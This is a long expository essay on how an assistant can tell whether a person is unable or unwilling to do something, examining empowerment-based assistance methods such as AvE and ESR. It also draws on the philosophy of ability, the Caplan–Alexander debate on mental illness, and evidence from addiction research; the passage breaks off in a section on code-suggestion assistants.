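# Telling Inability from Unwillingness When Inferring What People Can Do from Their Behaviour

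## Why an assistant must know what a person can do

Inferring ability from behaviour means working out what a person could do by watching what she does. Ability here means how reliably she would bring about an outcome in given circumstances if she tried. Willingness means whether she would choose an option, given its benefits and drawbacks for her, if it were available. The inference is difficult when an observer thinks an option is possible but never sees her choose it (an unexercised option), because her behaviour alone rarely shows whether she was unable or unwilling.

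When a child leaves a puzzle unfinished, developmental psychologists have to work out whether the child was unable or unwilling to finish it. Rehabilitation clinicians face the same problem when a patient stops using one arm. It now matters in artificial intelligence too. Some researchers propose assistants that would increase a person's control over her surroundings without first learning her goals, but such an assistant still has to know what she can already do.

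Suppose an assistant, such as a household robot, has watched a woman at home for a year. Every day she uses the kitchen, living room and bedroom on the ground floor, but she has never gone up to the studio. The assistant could install a stairlift. This would give her access to the studio if she can't climb the stairs, but if she climbs them easily and has no interest in the studio, it would only narrow the staircase. Her behaviour is consistent with both explanations, so the assistant can't tell from it whether the lift would help her.

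### The house as a decision process

Researchers usually describe situations like this one with a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of acting over time. A *state* is whatever about the situation matters for what happens next, which here is just the room she is in. An *action* is something she can attempt, such as "go to the kitchen" or "go to the studio". A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state when she attempts a given action in a given state. Her *policy* gives the probability that she attempts each action in each state. Her *reward function* assigns a number to how much she values each state or action, perhaps 2 for an hour in the kitchen and minus 3 for a climb. A *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into her policy.

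In these terms, inability belongs to the transition function and unwillingness to the reward function. If she is unable to reach the studio, she attempts "go to the studio" and is still in the living room afterwards. If she is unwilling, the action would work, but the studio is worth too little to her or climbing the stairs takes too much effort. Her policy looks the same in both cases, with no visits to the studio.

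Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the person's actions depend on her rewards. In the usual formulation, set out in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the algorithm is also given the transition function, so only the reward is unknown. Even then, the answer is not unique, because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good and so fits any behaviour.

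In the studio example, the important part is the transition function. If the assistant wrongly models her as able to climb the stairs, inverse reinforcement learning will tend to attribute her absence from the studio to her tastes. It will infer that the studio, less the trouble of the climb, is worth less to her than the rooms downstairs. The assistant would then be mistaking the effect of a bad knee for a dislike of painting. Her later behaviour may never correct the mistake, because she will continue to stay downstairs.

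### Why researchers tried to help without inferring goals

The established way to build an assistant is to have it infer a person's goal and then help her reach it. A common formal setting is the assistance game, in which human and robot share a reward function that only the human knows. If the assistant infers the wrong goal, it gives the wrong help. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) points to two of the many ways this can happen: people may not act as the assistant's model assumes, and the assistant's list of candidate goals may leave out the real one.

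They tested the second possibility on a grid. A simulated person headed for a goal square but was hemmed in by blocks too heavy for her to move. The assistant could move the blocks and see where she and the blocks were, but it could not see the goal. In the harder arrangement, she was at the centre of the grid with blocks on all four sides, and the researchers ran 100 trials with random goals. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements got her there every time when it considered only two candidates and one of them was the true goal. She reached the goal in 55% of trials when neither candidate was the true goal, and in 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on the real goal and she walked up to it and waited. The assistant learned nothing new from her waiting, so neither of them moved again.

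An assistant that instead tried to increase the number of distinct situations she could reach succeeded in every trial. It took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for goal inference with the right short list. Du and colleagues concluded that goal inference is preferable when the possible goals are few and correctly specified. The alternative is therefore appealing mainly outside the laboratory, where nobody can write down such a list.

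Later work added reasons. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) noted that people do not always act in the best way to reach their stated goals, may not know their goals, and change their preferences. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave a more practical reason. Coding assistants often write a long block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, which she accepts and then has to repair. Asking her questions interrupts her work, and collecting human ratings for training is expensive. Their assistant writes only the code it can predict with confidence and leaves the open choices to the programmer. In a study with 18 participants, 78% said they would enjoy using it more than an ordinary model with a cap on suggestion length. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, but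 that result could easily be chance in a group of that size.

People have many goals, which change and are hard to infer from behaviour. Goal-agnostic assistance, meaning help that does not depend on knowing a person's goal, seems to avoid these problems, but the assistant still needs some other quantity to increase.

### Empowerment

Most of this work starts from empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced in *Empowerment* for a different purpose. They wanted a general measure of how well placed an organism or robot is, one that would work across tasks without being redesigned. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with money have little in common except that each has more options than it otherwise would. Counting the available actions would be a crude measure of this, because different actions can lead to the same result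 and the same action can lead to different ones, so they used information theory instead.

*Mutual information* measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Write $A$ for the person's action and $S'$ for the state that follows. The mutual information between them is

$$I(A;S') = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

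Here $p(a)$ is how often she takes action $a$, $p(s'\mid a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $p(s')$ is how often that state occurs overall. If she picks one of four rooms at random and always gets there, anyone who finds her in a room knows which action she took, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If every action leaves her in the living room, finding her there reveals nothing about what she tried, and the mutual information is zero even if she has a hundred actions.

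Empowerment is the largest value that this quantity can take over all the ways she might distribute her choices:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

Engineers call this expression the capacity of a communication channel, the most information a sender can get through to a receiver. Klyubin and colleagues treated the action as the signal sent and the agent's own later sensor reading as the signal received. They also allowed $A$ to be a sequence of actions, with the reading taken at the end. Work on assistance generally replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world.

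Maximization makes goals unnecessary. Mutual information depends both on how often she chooses each action and on what happens when she does. Taking the maximum over $p(a)$ removes her actual habits and leaves only $p(s'\mid a)$. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues described empowerment as how much the agent "could do in principle", which generally differs from the change it actually makes. The definition uses no reward function, so it doesn't require knowing what she wants. But it relies entirely on $p(s'\mid a)$, which describes what would happen if she tried each action, and that is her ability.

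An example from the companion paper shows how much this matters. An agent on an open grid can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring squares. In five moves it can end up on any of 61 squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits. If a box is added and the agent can perceive its position, the agent's empowerment near the box depends on whether it can push the box. If it can't, its empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box cuts off a few squares. If it can, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it also controls where the box ends up. Klyubin and colleagues knew whether the agent could push the box because they wrote the simulation, but an outsider who watched an agent that never touched the box would not know.

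### What the stairlift is worth

Suppose the woman in the house can reliably reach any room her abilities allow within the next hour. If she can climb the stairs, she can reach four rooms, so her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If she cannot, trying the stairs leaves her in the living room, so she has only three possible outcomes and her empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. With a working lift she has 2 bits in either case, so the lift adds about 0.42 bits if she is unable to climb and nothing if she is able but unwilling.

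Ability also comes in degrees. Suppose her attempts at the stairs succeed with probability $p$ and otherwise leave her in the living room. Finding her there then no longer shows whether she tried to reach the studio, and the maximum is $\log_2\!\left(3 + p(1-p)^{(1-p)/p}\right)$ bits.

| How often an attempt at the stairs succeeds | Empowerment without the lift | Empowerment with the lift | Gain from the lift |
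|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Half the time | 1.70 bits | 2 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Nine times in ten | 1.89 bits | 2 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Always | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

The table doesn't account for what she wants. An unable woman who would never go to the studio also gains 0.42 bits, so this measure may not be a good proxy for help. The more immediate problem is that the assistant doesn't know which row applies. She hasn't made a single attempt in a year, which is consistent with every row.

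The assistant also cannot avoid the problem by measuring only the control she exercises. Myers and colleagues call this effective empowerment, the information her actions carry about future states under her actual behaviour. If she divides her time evenly among the three downstairs rooms, her effective empowerment is 1.58 bits whether or not she could climb the stairs.

An assistant might assume by default that whatever she never does is impossible for her, but it would then install lifts for people who climb stairs every day in other buildings. Or it might assume that she can do whatever nothing visibly blocks. Du and colleagues gave the assistant in their grid experiment an assumption of this kind, that the person could move into any adjacent free space. This was true in their simulation. In the house, the same assumption would put the woman's empowerment at 2 bits from the start, so the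 assistant would never see a reason to install a lift, even if she badly needed one. Du and colleagues also illustrate their method with a robot that operates several doors, one of them too small for the person to pass through. The robot rightly leaves that door shut, but only because it knows the person's size.

Proposals that use other measures of control depend on the same thing. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) specifies a robot that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals but does make assumptions about how rational people are and what they expect of one another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the theory and measures a person's power by how reliably she would attain each of many possible goals. Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has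 $\log_2 k$ bits, so if the possible goals are to be in each of the four rooms, the figures for the certain cases stay the same. The robot takes as given a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. For the woman in the house, it must know what would happen if she wanted to be in the studio. She may never have wanted to be there, or she may want it every morning and have given up on the stairs. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour.

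Watching the woman for a second year would not settle whether she is unable or unwilling. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same record but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the record will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them, however long the record grows. The assistant needs something besides the record, such as a reliable statement from the woman, an intervention that changes what she can do, or a justified assumption that rules out one of the worlds. The remaining questions are which kinds of evidence can distinguish inability from unwillingness, and whether an assistant that gathers such evidence ends up inferring her goals after all.

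## What it means to be unable and what it means to be unwilling

The simplest account of ability, which philosophers call the conditional analysis, explains what a person can do with an if-then claim. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Other versions replace trying with choosing or wanting. On the version based on trying, the woman who never visits her studio can get there if an attempt at the stairs would succeed, even if she never makes one, so the account covers unexercised options.

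David Hume proposed the analysis in 1748 as part of his account of free will (Sekatskaya and Schurz, 2021), and G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer developed it in the twentieth century. It was popular among analytic philosophers until John Austin in 1961 and Keith Lehrer in 1968 described cases that it seems to get wrong.

### Missed putts, missing racquets and phobias

In Austin's example, a good golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He tried and failed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Yet he seems right that he could have. Conversely, a beginner who sinks a long putt by luck on her first attempt succeeded when she tried, but nobody would conclude that she is able to sink long putts.

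Both cases are easier to describe if ability comes in degrees. Perhaps the golfer would hole 98 of 100 similar putts and the beginner 2 of 100. A single attempt is weak evidence about either rate. A success rate also means little until someone specifies which circumstances count as similar. If every detail stays fixed, down to the angle of the golfer's wrist, he may miss all 100. If everything varies, including the distance to the hole, the rate describes his putting in general rather than his ability to make this putt.

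Circumstances can also leave a skilled person with no opportunity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet or ball. She has the *general ability* to serve, because she has trained and has served many times, but she lacks the *specific ability*, because she can't serve where she is now. With a racquet and ball at the service line, she has both. An assistant needs to know which ability is missing, because a key will help the woman in the house if only a locked studio door is stopping her, but not if she has lost the strength to climb the stairs.

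Lehrer's objection is harder to answer. Suppose a woman has such a severe phobia of red sweets that she can't bring herself to reach for one. Her arm works and a bowl of them is in front of her, so if she tried to take one, she would succeed. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she can take one, but it seems she can't, because she can't try. A person in a coma is a more extreme case, since she would try to sit up only if she were no longer in the coma, and then she would probably succeed.

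The natural fix is to add that she must also be able to try, but this explains ability in terms of ability. Another approach treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue that this approach inherits some of the older approach's problems.

The phobia is also hard to place in the decision process from the first section. The action would work, so the transition function is normal. The woman may love red sweets, so her reward function may be normal too. The obstacle is in the process that turns what she wants into what she does, but an observer sees only that she never takes a sweet.

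### Four reasons for staying downstairs

Suppose an attempt at the stairs succeeds with probability $p$. Being in the studio is worth $v$ more to the woman than staying in the living room, and each attempt costs her $c$ in pain, time and effort, whether or not it succeeds. If she weighs these things sensibly, she will try only when $pv > c$. Four quite different situations can keep her downstairs:

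| Why she stays downstairs | Chance of success, $p$ | Value of the studio, $v$ | Cost of an attempt, $c$ | Expected gain, $pv - c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her legs can't carry her up | 0 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Her knee gives way on half her attempts | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| She always gets there, but in severe pain | 1 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| She has no interest in the studio | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

An observer who sees no attempts learns only that $pv$ is no greater than $c$. The first row is clearly inability and the last is clearly unwillingness. The second is a partial inability that gives her a good reason not to try. People disagree about the third row, the painful climb.

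The first section placed inability in the transition function and unwillingness in the reward function, but a modeller could put the woman's pain on the stairs in either. Recording it as a reward of −8 makes her able but unwilling, while recording that she turns back halfway makes her unable. Both models predict that she will stay downstairs. In the first model, a lift adds nothing to her empowerment, but it would spare her the pain, and she might then paint every morning.

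The effort and discomfort an action involves also affect the chance of success. Suppose she starts to climb, stops at the sixth step because her knee hurts, and comes back down. She tried and failed if trying means putting up with ordinary discomfort, but she gave up if it means bearing any amount of pain. So her success rate is undefined until someone specifies how much effort counts as trying.

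### Would she do it at gunpoint?

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to classify doubtful cases in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), a defence of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain a consumer's choices by her budget, which limits what she can have, and her preferences, which determine what she picks within those limits. Caplan argued that physical illness shrinks the budget, as when flu reduces how far someone can walk in a day, while most mental illness consists only of unusual preferences. On this view, an alcoholic has an exceptionally strong taste for alcohol but can stop drinking.

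Caplan's "Gun-to-the-Head Test" asks whether a person would behave differently under a strong enough threat. The argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a person does depends on which options are open to her and on how she ranks them.
2. A threat changes how she ranks her options but does not open any new ones.
3. Under the threat, she does something that she did not do before.
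4. Therefore the option was open to her all along, and she did not take it because she preferred something else.

Caplan supported the third premise with research showing that people buy less of a hard drug when its price rises, and that many heavy users will stop for a moderate payment. The second premise is more vulnerable. It is what economists call an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some factor changes what a person wants but not what she can do, or the reverse. Threats don't always satisfy it, since fear can make someone faster or more alert.

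The test is also weaker at showing inability than ability, as Caplan acknowledged. If the threat changes her behaviour, that can show she was able to comply all along. If it makes no difference, she is probably unable to comply, but she might simply prefer death.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) with two invented patients. Alice, who has depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, often calls in sick, can't concentrate at work and spends her free time in bed. Bob, an executive who trains for marathons, does the same for a week because he has flu. Both would like to be working hard. Caplan's theory treats Alice's behaviour as a preference and Bob's as a constraint, although they behave alike. Alexander concluded that Caplan was classifying them by the causes he assumed. He also described someone who goes to work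 after an hour's sleep. This person lacks a resource, which sounds like a constraint, but he also cares less about working well and more about getting home for a nap.

Caplan, in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, answered that his test already dealt with such cases. Flu lowers both his ability to lift weights and his desire to, while being sick of one's job lowers only desire. He accepted that some cases are hard to classify but thought they were few. He also insisted that the two categories cover every case, because anyone who does something either wanted to or had to. Alcoholics may say they can't stop, but he pointed out that people also say "I can't come to your party" when they don't want to go.

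Alexander's next reply, *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), argued that people with flu are bothered by feeling too ill to work, not by how much they can lift, and that they would work at gunpoint. The same applies to other physical illnesses. Alexander once had a form of shingles that itched badly without a visible rash, and he would have sat on his hands if someone had threatened to kill him for scratching. Someone with a migraine would go to a bright, noisy room at gunpoint. Caplan's test would therefore classify shingles as a preference for scratching and a migraine as a preference for dark rooms. Caplan could object that a migraine hurts, but Alexander could reply that depression is painful too.

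Alexander also explained why a threat can change behaviour without showing that the person was free to act differently before. In his example, a woman's wish to attend her child's wedding has a strength of 100, but a migraine gives her an urge to stay in her room with a strength of 200. She misses the wedding and is miserable about it. If someone had threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death, with a strength of 9,999, would have got her there. Without the threat, she had no motive strong enough to overcome the migraine. Caplan's test counts both her wishes as preferences, but Alexander calls her wish to attend a goal, because she endorses it, and her wish to stay in her room an urge, because she would rather not have it.

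Alexander's strongest argument, in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, concerns gradual differences. He imagined a runner who normally stops, tired, after 5 kilometres. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another kilometre, and he does. The demon repeats the threat, and he runs one more. The demon then threatens his family and offers him a million dollars, and he manages another 100 metres. When the demon demands 100 metres more, he collapses. The test implies that he merely preferred not to run 7.1 kilometres but was unable to run 7.2. Yet the difficulty is of the same kind at both distances and only slightly greater at the second.

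Caplan is right that every case falls into one of the two categories once the size of the threat is fixed, because the runner either covers the distance under that threat or doesn't. But a different threat could move the boundary, and Caplan gives no reason why a threat of death should set it. Alexander suggested that he might hold his breath a second longer to save the world than to save himself. A threat of death is also a poor standard for many practical purposes. The woman in the house might climb the stairs to escape a flood, but it doesn't follow that she could use the studio every day.

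Caplan also worried that, if constraints and preferences are so hard to separate, same-sex attraction could be called a constraint, like paralysis. Alexander answered that calling something a disease always involves a value judgement, even when that judgement is easy, as it is for cancer. An observer who wants to know what someone can do can ask how much that person would have to endure or give up to do it, without deciding whether the person is ill.

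### What incentives show about addiction

Research on addiction provides some evidence in this dispute. Philosophers often use a person with an addiction as an example of someone who can't do otherwise, assuming that her desire for the drug is irresistible. In *Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2013) argues instead that addiction can impair control without removing it.

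One of her reasons resembles Caplan's test, but with rewards instead of threats. In an interview with Meghan Winsby, she argued that if a desire were literally irresistible, incentives would make no difference to it. But people with addictions do respond to incentives, and they adjust their drug use to their immediate circumstances. Her example was contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients for abstaining, with vouchers they can exchange for goods or chances to win prizes. A systematic review by Carla Rash and colleagues drew on 112 treatment protocols from 77 studies, according to the psychiatry blog post *From the Editor*. *Addiction and autonomy* reports a growing consensus that desires for drugs are not irresistible, and lists further evidence, including the many people who quit voluntarily.

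Such a trial shows more about the group than about individual patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of patients abstain when a clinic offers rewards and 20% of a comparable group abstain without them. Then at least 30% of patients abstained because of the rewards, so they must have been able to abstain when rewards were offered. The 50% who kept using drugs may have been unable to stop, or the rewards may have been too small to persuade them.

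Pickard's evidence is also compatible with a weaker idea of compulsion. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* accepts that the response to incentives counts against a strong version of the view that addiction is a disease, but defends a weaker one. A desire can be very hard to resist without being irresistible, and a small chance of giving in can matter a great deal over time.

Caplan asked how incentives could change the behaviour of heavy drinkers if they literally can't stop. One way is that someone can be unable to stay sober for a year under ordinary conditions but able to do it with support, even though no single drink is irresistible. Suppose a man can refuse a drink on any given day with 99% reliability. If each day is independent of the others, his chance of staying sober for a year is $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6%. If a reward raised his daily reliability to 99.9%, that chance would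 rise to about 69%. Alexander described a man of this sort, who attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after one very bad day and then attempts suicide out of shame.

### A working definition

A person is *able* to bring about an outcome in circumstances $C$, with effort up to a limit $E$, if she would succeed at least a fraction $r$ of the time when she tried:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{she tries, in } C, \text{ with effort up to } E) \ge r.$$

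Effort here includes pain, time, money and risk. If the probability is below $r$, she is *unable* by that standard. She may be unwilling as well, like Caplan with flu.

With $r$ at 90%, Austin's golfer is able to hole short putts despite his miss, and the lucky beginner is unable to sink long ones. The tennis player is able to serve when $C$ includes a racquet and a court, but not when she is at home without them. The runner is able to run 7.1 kilometres if $E$ includes what he would endure to save his family, but only about 5 kilometres if $E$ is what he would put into an ordinary run.

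How much the lift adds depends on the effort limit. Suppose the woman never reaches the studio with the effort of an ordinary morning, reaches it half the time if she accepts a sore knee for the rest of the day, and reaches it nine times in ten if she puts up with severe pain. By the figures in the first section, the lift adds 0.42, 0.30 or 0.11 bits respectively. Empowerment uses the probability of success directly, so it needs $C$ and $E$ but no threshold $r$.

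The effort limit also has to be independent of how much she wants this particular outcome. If $E$ were the most effort she was willing to make to reach the studio, a woman with no interest in painting would make no effort, never get there and count as unable when she was only unwilling. An assistant could instead set the limit at the effort she puts into other everyday tasks, or at a level most people would find reasonable. Either choice requires judging how much hardship she should have to bear before the assistant helps.

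Some cases still have no sharp answer. Phobias are difficult because the definition begins with trying. One option is to count the phobic woman's struggle to make herself try as part of the effort. She is then unable to take a red sweet at ordinary effort, but perhaps able to at very high effort. If no incentive would get her to reach for the bowl, though, she would behave just like someone who would rather die than touch a red sweet, and Caplan would call that a preference.

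Any threshold will also separate people who are almost alike. Alexander imagines a demon using a dimmer switch to control the nerves in his legs. At 25% he can shuffle a short distance in extreme pain if his life depends on it, and at 24% he can't. Changing $E$ or $r$ would only move the boundary to another pair of equally similar cases.

Effort is also hard to compare between people. Two women may climb the same stairs at the same speed, one in mild discomfort and the other in severe pain. If the same limit on effort applies to both, the first may count as able and the second as unable, even though an observer who timed them would see no difference.

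## How empowerment methods represent human ability

To compute how much control a person has, an assistant needs a success rate for every action she could attempt, including those she never attempts. Designers have estimated these rates from a simulator, a record of past behaviour, a language model's predictions, and a model of how the person would act if she had each of many possible goals. The source of the rates largely determines whether the assistant could notice that the woman in the house needs a stairlift.

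### Random actions in a simulator

Du and colleagues' method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), rewards an assistant for general duties such as avoiding collisions and adds a bonus for the person's empowerment. In the grid experiment with the heavy blocks, the assistant estimated the bonus by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves, counting the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and taking the logarithm of the count.

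In the house, this count is right when every move either always works or never does, but it goes wrong when a move sometimes fails. Suppose the woman gets up the stairs on one attempt in ten. If the assistant simulates 1,000 random choices among the four rooms, about 25 will end in the studio. It will count four rooms, credit her with 2 bits and calculate that a lift would add nothing. The exact formula gives her about 1.60 bits, so the lift would add about 0.40 bits.

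Counting also doesn't work where positions vary continuously, because no two simulations end in exactly the same place. Du and colleagues instead measured the variance of the final states under random actions. If each room has its own 0-or-1 variable, the variances add up to 0.75 when she can climb and about 0.63 when she can't. But a faulty lift that took her to a random room, whichever button she pressed, would also score 0.75, although she would have no control over where she went. Du and colleagues acknowledged that their variance measure assumes random disturbances are small and equally strong everywhere.

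Du and colleagues tested the variance measure with people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" program could override the player's inputs. It received the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each state and gave the copilot a small bonus based on how spread out the final positions were. The bonus is larger when the craft is steady, because a pilot can still take it in many directions.

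Each of the 20 participants practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. The order was balanced, and participants did not know how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference very unlikely to be chance. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated it higher for control over the craft (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Several players said they gained stability but lost some command of the side thrusters. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered without landing.

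The study is good evidence that a steadier craft is easier to land. It provides little evidence about how to measure a particular person's ability, because the bonus depends only on the craft and so is the same for an expert as for someone who has never played. Du and colleagues also tested simulated pilots, and one that never touched the controls still landed in 9.7% of rounds with the bonus copilot and 5.9% with the other. In the house, a simulator that models ordinary human legs would likewise give every resident the same figure.

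### Learning from recorded behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), a method that needs no simulator of the person's body. It starts from a record of what the person and the robot did in each situation, and which situation followed a random number of steps later.

1. A neural network learns to score how well a later situation fits an earlier one together with both parties' actions. It practises by picking the situation that really followed out of a set that also includes situations from other moments. Researchers call this contrastive learning.
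2. A second score does the same job without information about the person's action.
3. The difference between the scores estimates how much more likely her action made that particular future. Its average, apart from a constant, is the mutual information between her actions and the future.
4. The robot learns by trial and error to act in ways that make the difference large.

This average is her effective empowerment. Myers and colleagues used it instead of the maximum partly because an assistant has samples of her current behaviour but none of the behaviour that would maximize her influence. They also considered it an advantage that the robot helps her reach the states she wants instead of all states, so a lift to a studio she would never visit brings it no reward.

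In the house, effective empowerment is easy to work out. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about where she will be minus the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows her action. If her moves always work and each leads to a different room, knowing the action removes all the uncertainty. The result is the entropy of her choices:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A) = H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

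Suppose she spends 50% of her hours in the living room, 30% in the kitchen and 20% in the bedroom, choosing afresh each hour. Over a one-hour horizon, her effective empowerment is about 1.49 bits. If she takes up cooking and the split becomes 90% kitchen and 5% for each of the other rooms, her effective empowerment falls to about 0.57 bits, even though her abilities haven't changed. The studio doesn't affect either figure, because an action she never takes has a weight of zero in the sum.

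In an example about two agents locked in separate rooms, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) wrongly attributes higher effective empowerment to the agent with a key, even if that agent chooses to stay inside. If neither agent ever leaves, their effective empowerment can be identical. The key raises that agent's maximum empowerment, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls *potential empowerment* to distinguish it from effective empowerment.

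Effective empowerment can also fall when the assistant does the right thing. Suppose the woman can't climb and longs to paint. After the assistant installs the lift, she spends 90% of her time in the studio, 5% in the living room, 3% in the kitchen and 2% in the bedroom. Her potential empowerment rises from 1.58 to 2 bits, but her effective empowerment drops from 1.49 to 0.62 bits. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment would then have a reason to remove the lift. If she instead spent 40% of her time in the living room, 25% in the kitchen, 15% in the bedroom and 20% in the studio, her effective empowerment would rise to 1.90 bits. ESR can therefore detect that a lift matters to her only after she has one, and only if using it makes her location less predictable.

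### Results without real users

Myers and colleagues first tried ESR on the block-moving grid. With the original two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up earning about the same reward, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR earned clearly more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The "human" cook was a program trained by imitation. ESR had the highest average score in each of three kitchens:

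| Kitchen layout | ESR | Assistant that infers rewards | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The random assistant beat AvE in all three kitchens and beat the reward-inferring assistant in two, so both are weak baselines here. The random assistant is a more informative baseline, and ESR beat it by about 21% to 40%.

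No real people took part, which Myers and colleagues listed as a limitation because people may not behave like the programs. The simulated partners had also never given up on anything. In the grid, the person always heads for her goal as soon as a path is clear, so removing an obstacle changes her behaviour at once, which gives the robot its signal. But a woman who stopped trying the stairs years ago might not go near a new lift for months.

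### What the theory behind ESR assumes

Two theoretical claims suggest that effective empowerment measures more than habit. One is a remark that equates it with the distance between the person's average future and the most extreme future that she can achieve. The distance here is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how different one probability distribution is from another. The remark states that

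$$I(A;S') = \max_a D_{KL}\big(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,p(s')\big).$$

In general this is false. Mutual information is the *average* of these divergences, weighted by how often she takes each action, so it equals the maximum only when every action she uses has the maximum value. If the maximum is taken over all available actions, no unused action may exceed that value either. These two conditions hold exactly when her choices achieve the channel's capacity, meaning her effective empowerment already equals her potential empowerment.

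With the 50/30/20 split, going to the living room has a divergence of 1 bit, the kitchen 1.74 and the bedroom 2.32. The average is 1.49 bits and the largest is 2.32. If she can climb, the divergence for the studio is infinite, because going there would put her somewhere she otherwise never is. If she can't, an attempt leaves her in the living room and the divergence is 1 bit. The right-hand side therefore depends on whether she can climb, while the left-hand side doesn't. The error doesn't affect the experiments, since ESR estimates the average, but it undermines Myers and colleagues' interpretation of the number as the size of the range of futures open to her.

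The other claim is their Theorem 3.1, which connects effective empowerment with reward. It concerns a *Boltzmann-rational* person, who chooses an action more often the more reward she expects from it. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly reward sways her. Write $\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}$ for her effective empowerment, added up over time, and $J$ for the reward she collects on average over many possible reward functions. If the calculation looks far enough ahead, the theorem gives

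$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. A robot that raises the left side therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the right side. The proof first bounds the information her actions carry about future states by the information they carry about her reward function. It then bounds that by the reward she earns.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first, *Skill Coverage*, requires the possible reward functions to be spread evenly, so that no state is more likely to be wanted than another. $J$ is then an average over women whose wants are spread evenly across all states, and the theorem guarantees nothing about one woman with particular wants. A woman who paints from morning to night has almost no effective empowerment, but she may have exactly the life she wants. Myers and colleagues noted that an uneven spread would need a correction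 favouring the states people are more likely to want.

*Ergodicity* requires that under some pair of human and robot policies, every state has a positive chance of occurring. A house where the robot could carry her upstairs meets this condition even if she can't climb a single step, so the assumption concerns what the two could reach together and leaves open what she can do herself. The proof also needs a stronger condition, that her long-run location doesn't depend on where she starts under the policies she and the robot actually follow. This condition fails if she can't climb and the robot never carries her, because she will never get from the living room to the studio, even if another pair of policies would get her there.

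Assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational is enough to remove the original problem. With four actions, $\beta = 1$ and values between 0 and 1, she takes even her least favoured action at least about 11% of the time. She would attempt the stairs nearly every day, and the assistant would soon see whether she got to the top. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a person who never tries.

### Predictable text as a sign of low empowerment

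Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code. In their version, the state is the text so far and the person's action is what she types next. The assistant should write the text that would give her little influence if she typed it herself, and then stop.

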